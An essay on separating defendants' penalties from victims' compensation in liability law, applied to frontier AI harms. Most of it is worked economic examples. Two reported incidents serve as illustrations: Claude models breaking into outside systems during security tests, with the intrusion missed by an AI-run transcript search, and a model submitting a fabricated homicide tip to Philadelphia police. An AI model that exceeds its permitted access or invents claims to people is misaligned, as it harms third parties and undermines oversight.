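# Separating penalties from victim compensation in liability for frontier AI harms

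## What does it mean to separate penalties from compensation?

Civil liability lets someone who has suffered harm sue whoever caused it and collect money from them. A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee pays the patient, and a factory that poisons a stream pays the farmers downstream. The injured party normally starts the case, and a defendant who loses pays money rather than going to prison. The payment makes up for the loss as far as money can. Liability also helps prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to cause less.

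American officials now rely on that second effect to keep artificial intelligence safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks both expect existing liability law to do more good than new rules. But courts have few precedents to go on. They have yet to settle how careful a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who deploys the model. An older and more general question is how much the defendant should pay, and whether the victim should receive all of it.

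Under coupled liability, the rule in ordinary lawsuits, the defendant's payment equals the victim's award, apart from legal costs. Under decoupled liability, which Polinsky and Che (1991) analysed in *Decoupling Liability*, a court, an agency or a legislature sets the payment and the award separately. The state keeps the difference if the payment is larger and supplies it if the award is larger.

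### Why one sum can fail at both jobs

In economics, care is whatever a developer spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe, such as longer testing, tighter restrictions on what a model can do, or a delayed release. How much care a developer takes depends on its expected liability, which is the payment multiplied by the probability of having to make it.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and there is a 60% chance that the agent will do $1 million of damage to another business. A $400,000 safeguard would cut that chance to 10%. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $500,000 of expected harm. If the victim can always trace the damage to the developer and collect $1 million, buying the safeguard also saves the developer money. Without it, the developer expects to pay $600,000 in compensation. With it,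 the developer expects to pay $500,000 in total, $400,000 for the safeguard and $100,000 in compensation.

Now suppose that victims trace this kind of damage to the developer only one time in ten. Expected liability without the safeguard falls to $60,000, so the developer won't spend $400,000 on the safeguard. To restore the original incentive, the payment in the one traced case has to rise to about $10 million, a damage multiplier of ten. Under coupled liability, the business in that case receives the whole payment, ten times its $1 million loss, while the other nine get nothing. If the court orders $1 million instead, the award matches the business's loss, but the developer skips the safeguard.

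The example assumes strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Under negligence, the defendant pays only if its care fell short of a standard, so a developer that bought the safeguard would owe nothing. Polinsky and Che point out that in principle this rule could work without lawsuits, because everyone meets the standard if it is clear and the payment for missing it is large enough. In practice, defendants are unsure where the standard lies, and judges and juries misjudge how careful a defendant was, so some suits still occur. Negligence also does not solve the tracing problem, because a developer that skips the safeguard still saves $400,000 and expects to pay $60,000.

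It is tempting to conclude that the two sums have nothing to do with each other. They do, and the link runs through the victim's decision to sue. In Polinsky and Che's model the injurer chooses a level of care, *c*, that makes this total as small as possible:

*c* + *p*(*c*) × *F*(*x*) × (*y* + *b*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *y* is the defendant's payment, and *b* is the defendant's legal cost. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the victim sues when the award is *x*. It rises with the award because victims sue only when they expect to win more than the suit will cost them. If the award is zero, nobody sues, so even an enormous payment deters nobody unless a public authority brings the case.

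### Four ways to set the two sums

The table applies each possible arrangement to a victim who lost $1 million. The amounts are illustrations.

| Arrangement | Defendant pays | Victim receives | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment equals award | $1 million | $1 million | Neither gains nor pays |
| Payment exceeds award | $10 million | $1 million | Keeps $9 million |
| Penalty goes wholly to the state | $10 million | $1 million by another route | Keeps $10 million and may finance the other route |
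| Award exceeds payment | $300,000 | $1 million | Adds $700,000 |

Most civil cases fall in the top row. The court orders compensatory damages, which are meant only to restore the loss, and the victim receives them. But coupling alone does not determine the amount. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and the victim keeps those too unless a statute says otherwise.

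Some American states have let plaintiffs keep only part of their punitive damages. Polinsky and Che note that by 1991, a plaintiff who won punitive damages kept 67% of them in Colorado, 40% in Florida and, in specified circumstances, 25% in Iowa. The rest went to the state treasury or a public fund. The defendant therefore paid more than the victim received, but the victim still had to bring the lawsuit and win it.

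A public authority can seek a civil penalty, a sum owed for breaking a law, even if no victim has come forward. When the penalty goes wholly to the state, it compensates nobody, so victims need their own lawsuits or a compensation fund that pays them without a separate suit for each. If neither exists, they get nothing, however large the penalty.

In the last row, the public pays part of what the wrongdoer owes. This looks perverse, but Polinsky and Che argue that it can strengthen the wrongdoer's incentive to avoid harm. Every payment has a ceiling, perhaps because the defendant has no more money (is "judgment-proof") or because a larger sum would seem unfair. Once the payment reaches that ceiling, the only way left to strengthen the incentive is to make a lawsuit more likely, which a bigger award does. Polinsky and Che suggest a rough rule in which victims of small losses get a fraction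 of what the defendant pays and victims of large losses get a multiple of it. They acknowledge the danger that people will fabricate harms to collect the subsidy. If the threat of prosecution does not stop them, the state may have to narrow the gap between the award and the defendant's payment.

### Three features of AI harm that strain coupled liability

Some AI harms fit the ordinary model well enough. If an agent deletes a firm's customer database and the firm's logs record this, the firm knows what it lost and whom to blame. The model works less well when the loss is spread across many people, when nobody detects its source, or when nobody can put a price on it.

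When a harm is spread thinly across many people, few victims will sue. If an AI shopping assistant steers a million users to slightly worse deals and costs each of them $20, the total loss is $20 million. But because victims sue only when the award exceeds the cost of suing, the developer's expected liability is close to zero. A class action, in which one lawsuit represents many people with the same complaint, can help where the losses are alike and someone notices them. Raising each award until individual users find it worthwhile to sue would be a bad remedy, since it could produce a million lawsuits over losses of $20 each.

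Undetected harm is a different problem, because the loss may be large and the victim eager to sue. If an AI agent breaks into a company's server, the company may notice an intruder or nothing at all, and it has no particular reason to suspect a model, let alone to know which one. Even developers can miss such events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One intrusion dated from January 2026. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did), relied on an AI agent and missed the set that contained this intrusion. Staff found that set only in August,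 while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It could do so because it held the transcripts, which the owner of a hacked server would not have.

Some harms are hard to price. A chatbot may reveal a user's medical history to a stranger, a system may keep a frightened teenager talking until three in the morning, or people may stop trusting photographs of public events. Part of the difficulty is that courts have little evidence for putting a number on lost privacy, distress or eroded trust. But Polinsky and Che point out that even with better evidence, the right payment by the injurer would differ from the right award to the victim for such harms. Distress may not leave a victim needing much more money than before, so a person buying insurance in advance would buy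 little cover for it. The same person might have given a great deal to avoid the distress altogether, and the injurer should pay this larger amount. The argument depends on Polinsky and Che's stated assumption that the injury barely changes how useful money is to the victim. Someone who needs years of therapy, or who has to move house after a privacy breach, does need money, and for that part of the loss the payment and the award should be the same.

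### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident from 2026 partly shows all three features. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or send anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

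Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, more than ten weeks later. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on October 8, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until the company told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and when they searched the site's records they found it marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

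Compensatory damages for this incident come to almost nothing, and so does the developer's expected liability. No detective wasted a day on the tip. The city might bill for the time its staff spent looking up the entry. The murdered person's family may have felt real distress on learning of it, but a lawyer's first letter would probably cost more than a court would award them. If Anthropic had not disclosed the incident, potential plaintiffs would not have known whom to sue.

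The police still considered it serious that an AI system had made up a tip and presented it as coming from a person who knew something about a homicide. A tip line is useful only while officers can assume that a tip probably comes from someone who saw something. If thousands of agents submitted made-up tips, they would harm every police department and every family waiting for news, but none of these victims could prove its share of the damage.

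One can reasonably argue that a trivial harm deserves a trivial payment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". The company also disclosed the incident and, as Bot Mutiny reports, turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, without a lawsuit. Publicity evidently puts some pressure on companies, but only over incidents that become public. The law added little in this case. On the day of Anthropic's report, a new federal task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification but, by Eastland's account, did not specify the consequences.

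Anthropic would owe next to nothing if it paid only for the city's loss. An award large enough to make a developer check its test instructions more carefully would give Philadelphia a windfall for an entry that its own website had marked as spam. How much the developer pays and how much the victim receives are therefore two decisions that need to be examined separately.

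## Why might a defendant pay more than the victim receives?

The threat of being sued makes companies more careful, but lawsuits are expensive. Both sides pay lawyers, and society's only benefit from that spending is that the threat prevents some harm. If the defendant pays more than the victim receives, fewer lawsuits may prevent the same amount of harm. Polinsky and Che proved this in a simple model.

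### The model

The model has one potential injurer and many potential victims, one of whom suffers a loss if an accident happens. Victims who sue always win, but a trial costs some of them more than others because their time is worth more or their lawyers charge more. The injurer weighs risks by their average cost and chooses its care to minimise the total introduced earlier, *c* + *p*(*c*) × *F*(*x*) × (*y* + *b*). An accident costs it *F*(*x*) × (*y* + *b*) on average, the share of victims who sue at award *x* multiplied by the sum of the payment and its own trial cost. Its care depends only on this product, so a company that faces a 50% chance of a suit costing $120,000 after an accident takes as much care as one that faces a 25% chance of a suit costing $240,000.

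Society wants to minimise a different total:

*c* + *p*(*c*) × [*L* + *T*(*x*) + *F*(*x*) × *b*]

Here *L* is the victim's loss and *T*(*x*) is what victims spend on trials, averaged over all accidents. Neither the payment nor the award appears as a cost, because both only move money between the parties.

Any payment below the maximum possible can be raised to the maximum while the award is lowered to keep *F*(*x*) × (*y* + *b*) unchanged. The injurer then takes the same care as before, so accidents are no more frequent, but fewer victims sue and both sides' trial costs fall. The best payment is therefore the maximum.

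The economist Gary Becker had reasoned the same way about fines in 1968. Polinsky and Che concede that the conclusion is weaker if injurers dislike risk, because a small chance of a ruinous payment is then worse for them than paying the average amount for certain.

### The same care with fewer lawsuits

In this example, a trial costs the defendant $20,000, and victims' trial costs are spread evenly from zero to $200,000. The table compares ordinary coupled liability with two decoupled versions. Every dollar figure below the first two rows is an average per accident, including accidents that lead to no suit.

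| | Coupled | Decoupled | Decoupled further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment (*y*) | $100,000 | $220,000 | $940,000 |
| Award (*x*) | $100,000 | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Share of victims who sue | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Injurer's expected cost | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Both sides' litigation costs | $35,000 | $11,250 | $1,641 |
| Victims' expected award | $50,000 | $12,500 | $781 |
| State's expected receipts | $0 | $42,500 | $57,969 |

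With an award of $100,000, victims sue only if a trial would cost them less than that. Half of them do, spending $50,000 each on average, or $25,000 per accident. The defendant's legal costs add $10,000 per accident. Lowering the award to $50,000 reduces these costs to $6,250 and $5,000, because fewer victims sue and those who do spend less. The defendant's payment per suit is raised to offset the drop in suits, so its expected cost and its level of care stay the same.

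Victims' expected award falls from $50,000 to $12,500, or from $25,000 to $6,250 after legal fees. If each victim lost $100,000, three in four now get nothing, and the fourth wins $50,000 before legal fees. This plainly fails to compensate victims, but Polinsky and Che do not count the reduction in awards as a cost, because the state gains every dollar the victims lose.

The state now holds $42,500 per accident. If it could pass all of this on to victims, whether or not they sued, they would end up with $48,750 on average after legal costs, nearly twice what they keep under coupled liability. The gain equals the reduction in spending on lawyers. But the state would have to spend money finding and verifying victims who never went to court, and the model doesn't require it to do so.

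### When the award should be the larger sum

Polinsky and Che show that a bigger award can strengthen deterrence once the defendant's payment has reached its ceiling. People often leave this out when they cite them for the idea that victims should receive less. A bigger award also makes the injurer spend more on care and leads to more suits, which use up resources. A victim who only just decides to sue spends almost the whole award on the trial, and the defendant spends *b*. When the loss is tiny, the extra suits are not worth their cost, and the best award shrinks towards zero. When the loss is enormous, they are worth almost any cost, so the best award keeps rising and eventually exceeds the payment.

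Suppose the payment is capped at $100,000, the victim would lose $5 million, and trial costs are as before. A $10,000 safeguard would cut the chance of an accident from 12% to 2%. If the award is also $100,000, half the victims sue, and an accident costs the defendant $60,000 on average. The safeguard then saves the defendant only $6,000 on average, so the defendant doesn't buy it, although it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm.

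If the public adds $70,000 to each award, raising it to $170,000, 85% of victims sue. An accident then costs the defendant $102,000, and the safeguard saves it $10,200, so it buys the safeguard. With a 2% chance of an accident, the expected public cost is $1,190. Expected litigation costs fall from $4,200 to $1,785 because there are fewer accidents.

State top-ups are vulnerable to fraud. Two people could stage an accident, have one pay $100,000 and the other collect $170,000, and split the $70,000 difference. The larger the top-up, the more closely the state has to check that the harm happened.

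### Settlement can undo the arrangement

Most cases never reach trial. Polinsky and Che extend the model to let the plaintiff make one take-it-or-leave-it demand. In the example with a payment of $220,000 and an award of $50,000, suppose that settling costs each side $5,000. The defendant would lose $240,000 at trial, so it accepts any demand up to $235,000, and the plaintiff demands that amount. Settlement does not change the injurer's level of care, because the injurer loses $240,000 either way. It also does not change the number of suits, because a victim who would lose money at trial cannot credibly threaten to go to trial. But a plaintiff who would have won $50,000 in court receives $235,000, and the state collects nothing.

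If the defendant makes the offer, however, a plaintiff whose trial would cost $30,000 will accept as little as $25,000. The defendant then pays $30,000 in total instead of $240,000, which removes most of the deterrence. Polinsky and Che acknowledge in a footnote that it might then be better to discourage settlements. Under coupled liability, the same two parties would settle for between $75,000 and $115,000, so bargaining power matters much less.

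A court that can see the settlement can fix this by adjusting what each side pays and receives. American courts already have to approve many class-action settlements, but private deals are harder to police. When the award exceeds the payment, some plaintiffs instead refuse to settle because no defendant will offer what a trial would bring. In the $170,000 example, a public supplement of $55,000 to each settlement would be enough for every case to settle.

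### Fault and the information problem

The argument so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence as courts apply it in practice, with unclear standards and occasional mistakes, taking more care lowers the chance of being found negligent but doesn't eliminate it. Polinsky and Che point out that the argument still holds, so a higher payment and a lower award can produce the same level of care as coupled liability, with fewer suits.

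Polinsky and Che acknowledge that, to find the best amounts for the defendant to pay and the victim to receive, an agency would need to know how the award affects victims' willingness to sue, how the chance of a suit affects care, how care changes the total of its own cost and the expected harm, and which suits settle. They reply that rough estimates will do, and that finding the best single amount for both parties takes essentially the same information. This is a good answer for a regulator who is already doing the calculation, but a weaker one for an ordinary court, which sets compensatory damages by asking what the plaintiff lost and never has to estimate how anyone will respond. For harms from frontier AI, with few decided cases to learn from, even rough estimates would be guesses.

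### Higher stakes make for costlier trials

The basic model assumes that a trial costs the same whatever is at stake, but real litigants spend more when they have more to lose. Kahan and Tuckman (1995) accounted for this in *Special Levies on Punitive Damages*, a study of American laws that give the state part of a punitive award. Their results largely confirmed Polinsky and Che's. In cases that go to trial, plaintiffs who keep less of the award spend less on litigation, which lowers the defendant's expected payment. A higher payment could then restore deterrence at a lower total cost. They were less sure about settlement, where the effect could go either way. They also found that some of these levies have no effect when lawyers pursue their own interests instead of their clients'.

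Kahan and Tuckman looked at how a smaller award affects the plaintiff's effort. Choi and Sanchirico (2004), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, also looked at how a larger payment affects the defendant's effort, and came to a different conclusion. They cite a study of American civil cases in which median lawyer hours were more than two and a half times as high, and mean hours almost four times as high, when over $500,000 was at stake. Bigger cases may also be more complicated, so the stakes may not explain the whole gap, but they very probably explain some of it.

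Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning a $5 million claim. If a smaller award leads the plaintiff's lawyers to prepare less, and the chance of winning drops by one percentage point, the defendant's expected loss falls by $50,000. To restore it, the payment has to rise by about $102,000, since the defendant will pay the increase only 49% of the time. The defendant then has more to lose and hires more experts. On a $5,000 claim, an increase of only about $102 would offset the same drop. So in large cases, a small cut in the award requires a big rise in the payment, and the defendant's added legal spending can easily exceed what the plaintiff saves.

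Choi and Sanchirico conclude that when the potential harm and the defendant's wealth are both large enough, the best award to the plaintiff is at least as large as the best payment by the defendant. The result also holds if cases settle or if the loser pays both sides' costs, and it is stronger when plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the award. To reduce the number of suits, they prefer a filing fee to a smaller award. Both deter some people from suing, but a smaller award also weakens the cases of those who do sue.

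The proof requires either an adjustable filing fee or that the cost of each suit matter more than the number of suits. It also assumes that neither side's effort affects the other's. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Choi and Sanchirico (2002) found that an award below the payment was still best when the law needed only a little deterrence from each suit, but that the two sums became equal when it needed a lot. The worked example above is consistent with this. Its savings come from suits that victims no longer bring, and with a quarter of victims still suing, the defendant would have to spend $115,000 per trial instead of $20,000 to cancel those savings.

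The argument for giving victims a smaller award looks weak in the high-stakes cases against rich defendants that Choi and Sanchirico have in mind, such as a suit against a frontier developer over one large, traceable loss. It is stronger for small losses. If a public agency brings the case, cutting the victim's award need not weaken the prosecution, although the developer will still spend more on its defence as the penalty grows.

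### When the victims are customers

Some victims are the injurer's own customers. Garoupa and Sanchirico (2010), in *Decoupling as Transactions Tax*, argue that when the state keeps part of the payment, it is effectively taxing the original transaction. Suppose one customer in a thousand has an accident of the kind in the worked example. The seller expects to lose $60 per customer and adds that to the price, whether liability is coupled or decoupled. With coupled liability, the customer can expect to get $50 of it back as an award. With a payment of $220,000 and an award of $50,000, the customer can expect only $12.50 back, and the state can expect $42.50. Some people who would have benefited from buying the product will therefore go without it.

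This applies to a chatbot's subscribers but hardly to the owner of a server that somebody else's agent has broken into, because the owner bought nothing from the developer. The state could also remove the tax by returning the money to all customers, injured or not.

### Victims who protect themselves

Victims can often take steps to avoid being hurt, which the discussion so far has left out. A driver can stop at a crossing, or the pedestrian can wait until the road is clear. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) studies accidents that either side could prevent, but that the injurer could prevent with less effort or expense. If victims expect poor compensation, they have a reason to protect themselves, and an injurer who knows this can leave prevention to them. D'Antoni and Tabbach suggest that this helps to explain why drivers usually stop at crossings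 in parts of the United States and Canada while pedestrians in Italy and Israel have to look out for themselves, even though the liability rules are broadly similar.

One example used against Polinsky and Che assumes an accident that causes a loss of 200 and is certain to happen without precautions. Care by either side cuts the chance to 20%, at a cost of 60 to the injurer or 80 to the victim. A lawsuit costs half the victims 50 and the other half nothing. Under full compensation the injurer takes care, and the total cost is 105, made up of 60 for care, 40 for the remaining accidents and 5 for lawsuits. If the award is cut to 50 and the injurer's payment is raised to 400, victims with costly lawsuits stop suing. The injurer then pays 400 in half of accidents, so the expected payment per accident stays at 200, and the total cost falls to 100.

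Another outcome is possible if victims expect the injurer to be careless. Even a victim who can sue for free now bears 150 of the loss, so she would rather spend 80 on protecting herself and face a 20% chance of losing 150, for an average cost of 110. A victim who cannot afford to sue has even more reason to protect herself. Once all the victims protect themselves, the injurer's care would add nothing, so the injurer takes none. The total cost is then 120, which is worse than under ordinary liability, and nobody can tell in advance which outcome will follow.

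There are good replies, several from D'Antoni and Tabbach themselves. They find that a higher payment makes the better outcome more likely, and that compensation works whatever its source. In the example, insurance that paid victims a little over 100 would make protecting themselves a waste of money, so the injurer would have to take care again. The objection is therefore an argument against leaving victims uncompensated, and a state can largely meet it by collecting a penalty and paying victims by another route. For harms such as death, which no award can compensate, D'Antoni and Tabbach suggest regulating the injurer's conduct directly.

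In other accidents, both sides should take precautions, but full compensation removes the victim's reason to take them. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) considers a related case in which each party is both injurer and victim. Two self-driving cars collide, and each owner loses $25,000. If each pays for the other's loss, the payments cancel out and each owner bears $25,000, the same as with no liability, even though the accident cost $50,000 in total. If each instead pays $25,000 to the state and absorbs their own loss, each bears the full $50,000 and has the right incentive to buy a safer car and travel less. Shavell shows that the same holds if manufacturers pay the state and pass the cost on to owners as a charge per mile.

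Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls paying the state "so outlandish" that lawmakers are most unlikely to adopt it. He adds that if Shavell is right, legal systems have been moving in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. These objections are reasons to check Shavell's argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The bigger obstacle to applying it to AI in general is that usually only one party harms the other. A company whose database an agent deleted did no comparable harm to the agent's developer, so the payments would not cancel out.

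The case for giving victims less than the defendant pays therefore depends largely on whether victims' precautions are worth their cost. Firms should keep backups regardless of who pays for lost data, but it would be wasteful for every firm to build its own defences against AI agents that a developer could have restrained more cheaply.

### Losses that money does not replace

For harms such as distress, the payment needed to deter is larger than the award a victim would insure for, so the case for separate sums would hold even if suing were free. Polinsky and Che mention this argument only briefly, as a point that economists already widely accepted, but a numerical example shows how much the two sums can differ.

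Suppose one in a thousand users of a companion chatbot will suffer serious distress, and each user would pay $500 to remove the risk. Together, a thousand users would pay $500,000 to prevent one case, so a developer should pay $500,000 for causing one.

If distress lowers the same users' satisfaction by a fixed amount, *D*, whatever their wealth, they would buy no insurance against it. A user with wealth *w* has satisfaction *u*(*w*) when well and *u*(*w*) − *D* when distressed, so an extra dollar is worth *u*′(*w*) in both situations. Insurance takes money from people when they are well and gives it to them when they are distressed, which is worthwhile only if a dollar is worth more to them when they are distressed. The users would still pay about (1/1,000) × *D* / *u*′(*w*) for prevention, which can be a very large amount.

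No single sum can be both the right penalty and the right compensation. If the developer pays the victim $500,000, it has the right incentive to prevent the distress, but the price of the chatbot rises by $500 to cover an award that users would never have chosen to insure for. If it pays nothing, users avoid the unwanted insurance, but the developer has no reason to prevent the distress. Setting the penalty and the compensation separately avoids this problem, although, as Garoupa and Sanchirico warn, the state would then be taxing users' subscriptions unless it returned the money to users as a group.

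*D* stands only for the distress. Victims should still receive ordinary compensation for lost wages and therapy bills, and the award must be large enough to make a suit worthwhile unless a public authority brings the case.

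## How large should the penalty be when few harms are traced or can be priced?

Once the defendant's payment no longer has to match the victim's award, a court or agency needs another way to set it. The best-known method divides the harm by the detection probability, which is the chance that someone discovers the harm, traces it to the defendant and makes the defendant pay. If that probability is *p*, the damage multiplier is 1/*p*, which gave the multiplier of ten in the earlier example.

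### Where the multiplier comes from

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) finds an early version of this idea in the work of Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian reformer of criminal law, and a more explicit one in that of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham wrote that the law has to raise the punishment to make up for the fact that "there are always some chances of escape" (quoted in Calandrillo, *Penalizing Punitive Damages*).

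Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, brought the idea into modern economics. An offender in Becker's model compares the gain from an offence with its expected cost, so the state can discourage offences by catching more offenders or by punishing them harder. Since fines cost society less than police and courts, the cheapest policy is to fine very few offenders very heavily, the same reasoning that led Polinsky and Che to the maximum payment. Becker acknowledges that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay.

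Becker also concluded that if the state could catch every offender at no cost, the fine should equal the harm from one more offence. If catching offenders costs money, the fine should cover that cost too. A developer whose agent did $1 million of damage, and whose case cost a regulator $50,000 to investigate, would owe $1.05 million even if regulators detected every such case.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied the multiplier to the sums that American juries add to compensation. They argue that courts should ordinarily order punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Courts now consider instead how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a company might pay ten times the harm for an honest mistake because victims rarely discover such mistakes, but would pay only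 the harm itself for disgraceful conduct in full public view. They mention a possible exception for malicious acts, where the court may need to take away a gain that society does not count as a benefit.

Many people will find this hard to accept, because juries usually order punitive damages to express outrage. Polinsky and Shavell reply that punishing a corporation often hurts its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, adds that outrage is a poor guide to the size of an award. People rank wrongs consistently but disagree about how many dollars each one deserves, and juries had recently set punitive damages ranging from a tenth of compensatory damages to 410,000 times as much.

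### When the chance of paying depends on conduct

Craswell uses an example to show why the multiplier works and what it leaves out. A firm's plant has a 1% chance of leaking toxic waste and causing $6 million of damage. The firm can alter its operations to reduce the damage from a leak to $5 million, with the same 1% chance of a leak. Expected harm falls from $60,000 to $50,000, so the alteration is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm pays for every leak, the alteration also saves the firm $10,000.

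Now suppose the firm has only a 25% chance of paying for a leak. Its expected liability is $15,000 without the alteration and $12,500 with it, so the alteration saves only $2,500. The firm will turn down an alteration that costs $8,000, although society would gain from it. Quadrupling the payment raises the expected liabilities to $60,000 and $50,000 and restores the $10,000 saving.

Four is the right multiplier only because the chance of paying stays at 25% whatever the firm does. Suppose instead that the alteration lowers that chance to 10%, perhaps because investigators spend less time on smaller leaks. Without a multiplier, the firm's expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000, because the alteration reduces both the amount it would owe and its chance of having to pay. The $10,000 saving equals the expected harm prevented, so the firm has the right incentive even though most leaks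 still go unpunished. If the court multiplied every payment by four, the saving would be $40,000, and the firm would spend up to that much to prevent $10,000 of expected harm.

The table shows which payments give the firm the correct $10,000 incentive to alter its plant. Craswell calculated most of the figures, and the rest follow from the same arithmetic.

| Chance of paying, before and after the alteration | Multiplier recalculated for each firm | One multiplier for every firm | One fixed fine for every firm |
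|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 4 and 4 | 4 | No amount works |
| 25% and 20% | 4 and 5 | 2 | $20 million |
| 25% and 10% | 4 and 10 | 1 | $6.7 million |
| 25% and 5% | 4 and 20 | 0.8 | $5 million |

The single multiplier is

*m* = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) / (*p*₀*H*₀ − *p*₁*H*₁)

where *H*₀ and *p*₀ are the harm and the chance of paying without the alteration, and *H*₁ and *p*₁ are the same quantities with it. The faster the chance of paying falls as the firm improves, the smaller the multiplier should be. In the last row the firm should pay less than the harm it caused.

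A court can still use 1/*p* if it recalculates the multiplier for every defendant, but the result looks strange, and juries would probably dislike imposing it. In the third row, the firm that altered its plant pays $50 million for a leak, while the firm that did nothing pays $24 million. Craswell describes the larger multiplier as a tax on the improvement, which cancels the excessive reward the firm would otherwise get from its smaller chance of paying.

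A fixed fine stays the same however small the harm, so in this example it encourages the firm only to lower its chance of paying. If the alteration doesn't change that chance, even an enormous fine gives the firm no reason to make it. The fine would work better for a precaution that prevented leaks altogether.

Before a defendant pays, someone has to detect the harm, a victim or prosecutor has to bring a case, and a court has to find the defendant liable and set a sum. Craswell examines which of these steps depend on the defendant's conduct. Whether the police see a speeding driver depends mostly on where the patrol car is parked. But an officer is more likely to stop a driver who is thirty miles an hour over the limit than one who is five over, prosecutors concentrate on serious cases, and victims with large losses are more willing to hire lawyers. So in most fields, worse conduct raises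 the chance of paying.

For AI, the right multiplier depends largely on the kind of harm. If an agent wipes a company's database, the company will notice, and the more it lost, the more likely it is to investigate and sue, so a full 1/*p* multiplier would over-deter. If a shopping assistant costs each user $20 or $30, hardly anyone will sue over either amount, so the chance of paying barely changes with the size of the harm and the multiplier should be close to 1/*p*.

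Some safeguards even raise the chance of paying. A developer that records everything its agents do can catch failures sooner, but it also creates evidence against itself. Suppose the alteration in Craswell's example is a monitoring system that raises the firm's chance of paying from 25% to 30%. Expected liability is then $15,000 with or without the system, so no single multiplier, however large, gives the firm a reason to install it. Recalculating the multiplier to match the firm's chance of paying does, because a leak then costs the firm $16.7 million with monitoring and $24 million without it. A frontier developer's own logs are often the best evidence of what its models did, so there is good reason to lower the multiplier for developers that keep thorough records. Otherwise, large penalties could encourage developers to monitor less, even if they would never hide an incident.

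### Clear standards need less precision

A clear negligence standard can make the multiplier unnecessary. Suppose the alteration costs $8,000 and the law requires it. A firm that makes the alteration owes nothing for a leak, while a firm that doesn't has an expected liability of $15,000, even with only a 25% chance of paying. The firm therefore spends the $8,000. Raising the payment tenfold would change nothing, because a firm that complies never pays. The court only has to make the payment large enough to induce compliance and doesn't have to worry about making it too large.

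Ordinary damages are still too small to deter if the chance of detection is low enough. In the earlier example of the $400,000 safeguard, the payment would have to exceed about $6.7 million under a clear negligence standard, compared with $10 million under strict liability. Defendants can also sometimes owe less by proving that part of the loss would have happened anyway. If the firm in Craswell's example could show that proper care would still have led to a $5 million leak, it would owe only the extra $1 million. With a constant 25% chance of paying, the court would again need a multiplier of four.

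Most standards are less clear than that, and Craswell points out that the danger of over-deterrence then returns, because even a defendant that behaved well could face a large multiplier. Courts could respond by adjusting the standard instead of the penalty. If the right risk of a leak is 1% but weak enforcement leads firms to accept 1.5%, a legal limit of 0.75% would make 1.5% look worse in court, and firms would move back towards 1%.

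The standard of care for frontier developers is still unsettled, so for now a court could apply this approach only to narrow duties. A rule requiring developers to keep transcripts of their agents' actions for a year would be easy to check and hard to break by accident, whereas developers could not be sure what a duty to test a model "adequately" required.

### When lawsuits are expensive

A larger award can lead more victims to sue, which raises the injurer's chance of paying. Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, a University of Connecticut working paper, suppose that one victim in ten sues and that a court therefore multiplies damages by ten. If the larger award leads every victim to sue, the injurer pays ten times the harm it did. The right multiplier has to allow for the suits it attracts.

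Deterring every harm worth preventing may also cost too much once legal costs are counted. In one of their examples, an accident costs the victim $100, and $20 of care cuts the chance of an accident from 75% to 25%. A lawsuit costs each side $61. For the injurer to bear the whole cost of an accident, including the victim's legal bill, the payment has to be $161. The injurer then takes care, and the average cost to society is $20 plus 25% of $222 (the $100 harm and both sides' legal costs), or $75.50. If nobody could sue, the injurer would take no care, and the average cost would be 75% of $100, or $75. Deterrence costs 50 cents more than it saves, so the cheapest policy is an award below $61, at which no victim would sue.

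As legal costs rise relative to the harm, the payment needed for full deterrence rises, but the payment that minimises total cost falls towards zero. Hylton and Miceli acknowledge that minimising total cost lets injurers harm people without paying in full, which anyone who cares about correcting wrongs will reject. Using two RAND Corporation studies of American litigation, they give a preliminary estimate of roughly two for the fully deterring multiplier across the tort system. This estimate does not transfer to AI, because their model assumes that victims know who injured them, and an untraced intrusion would need a far larger multiplier.

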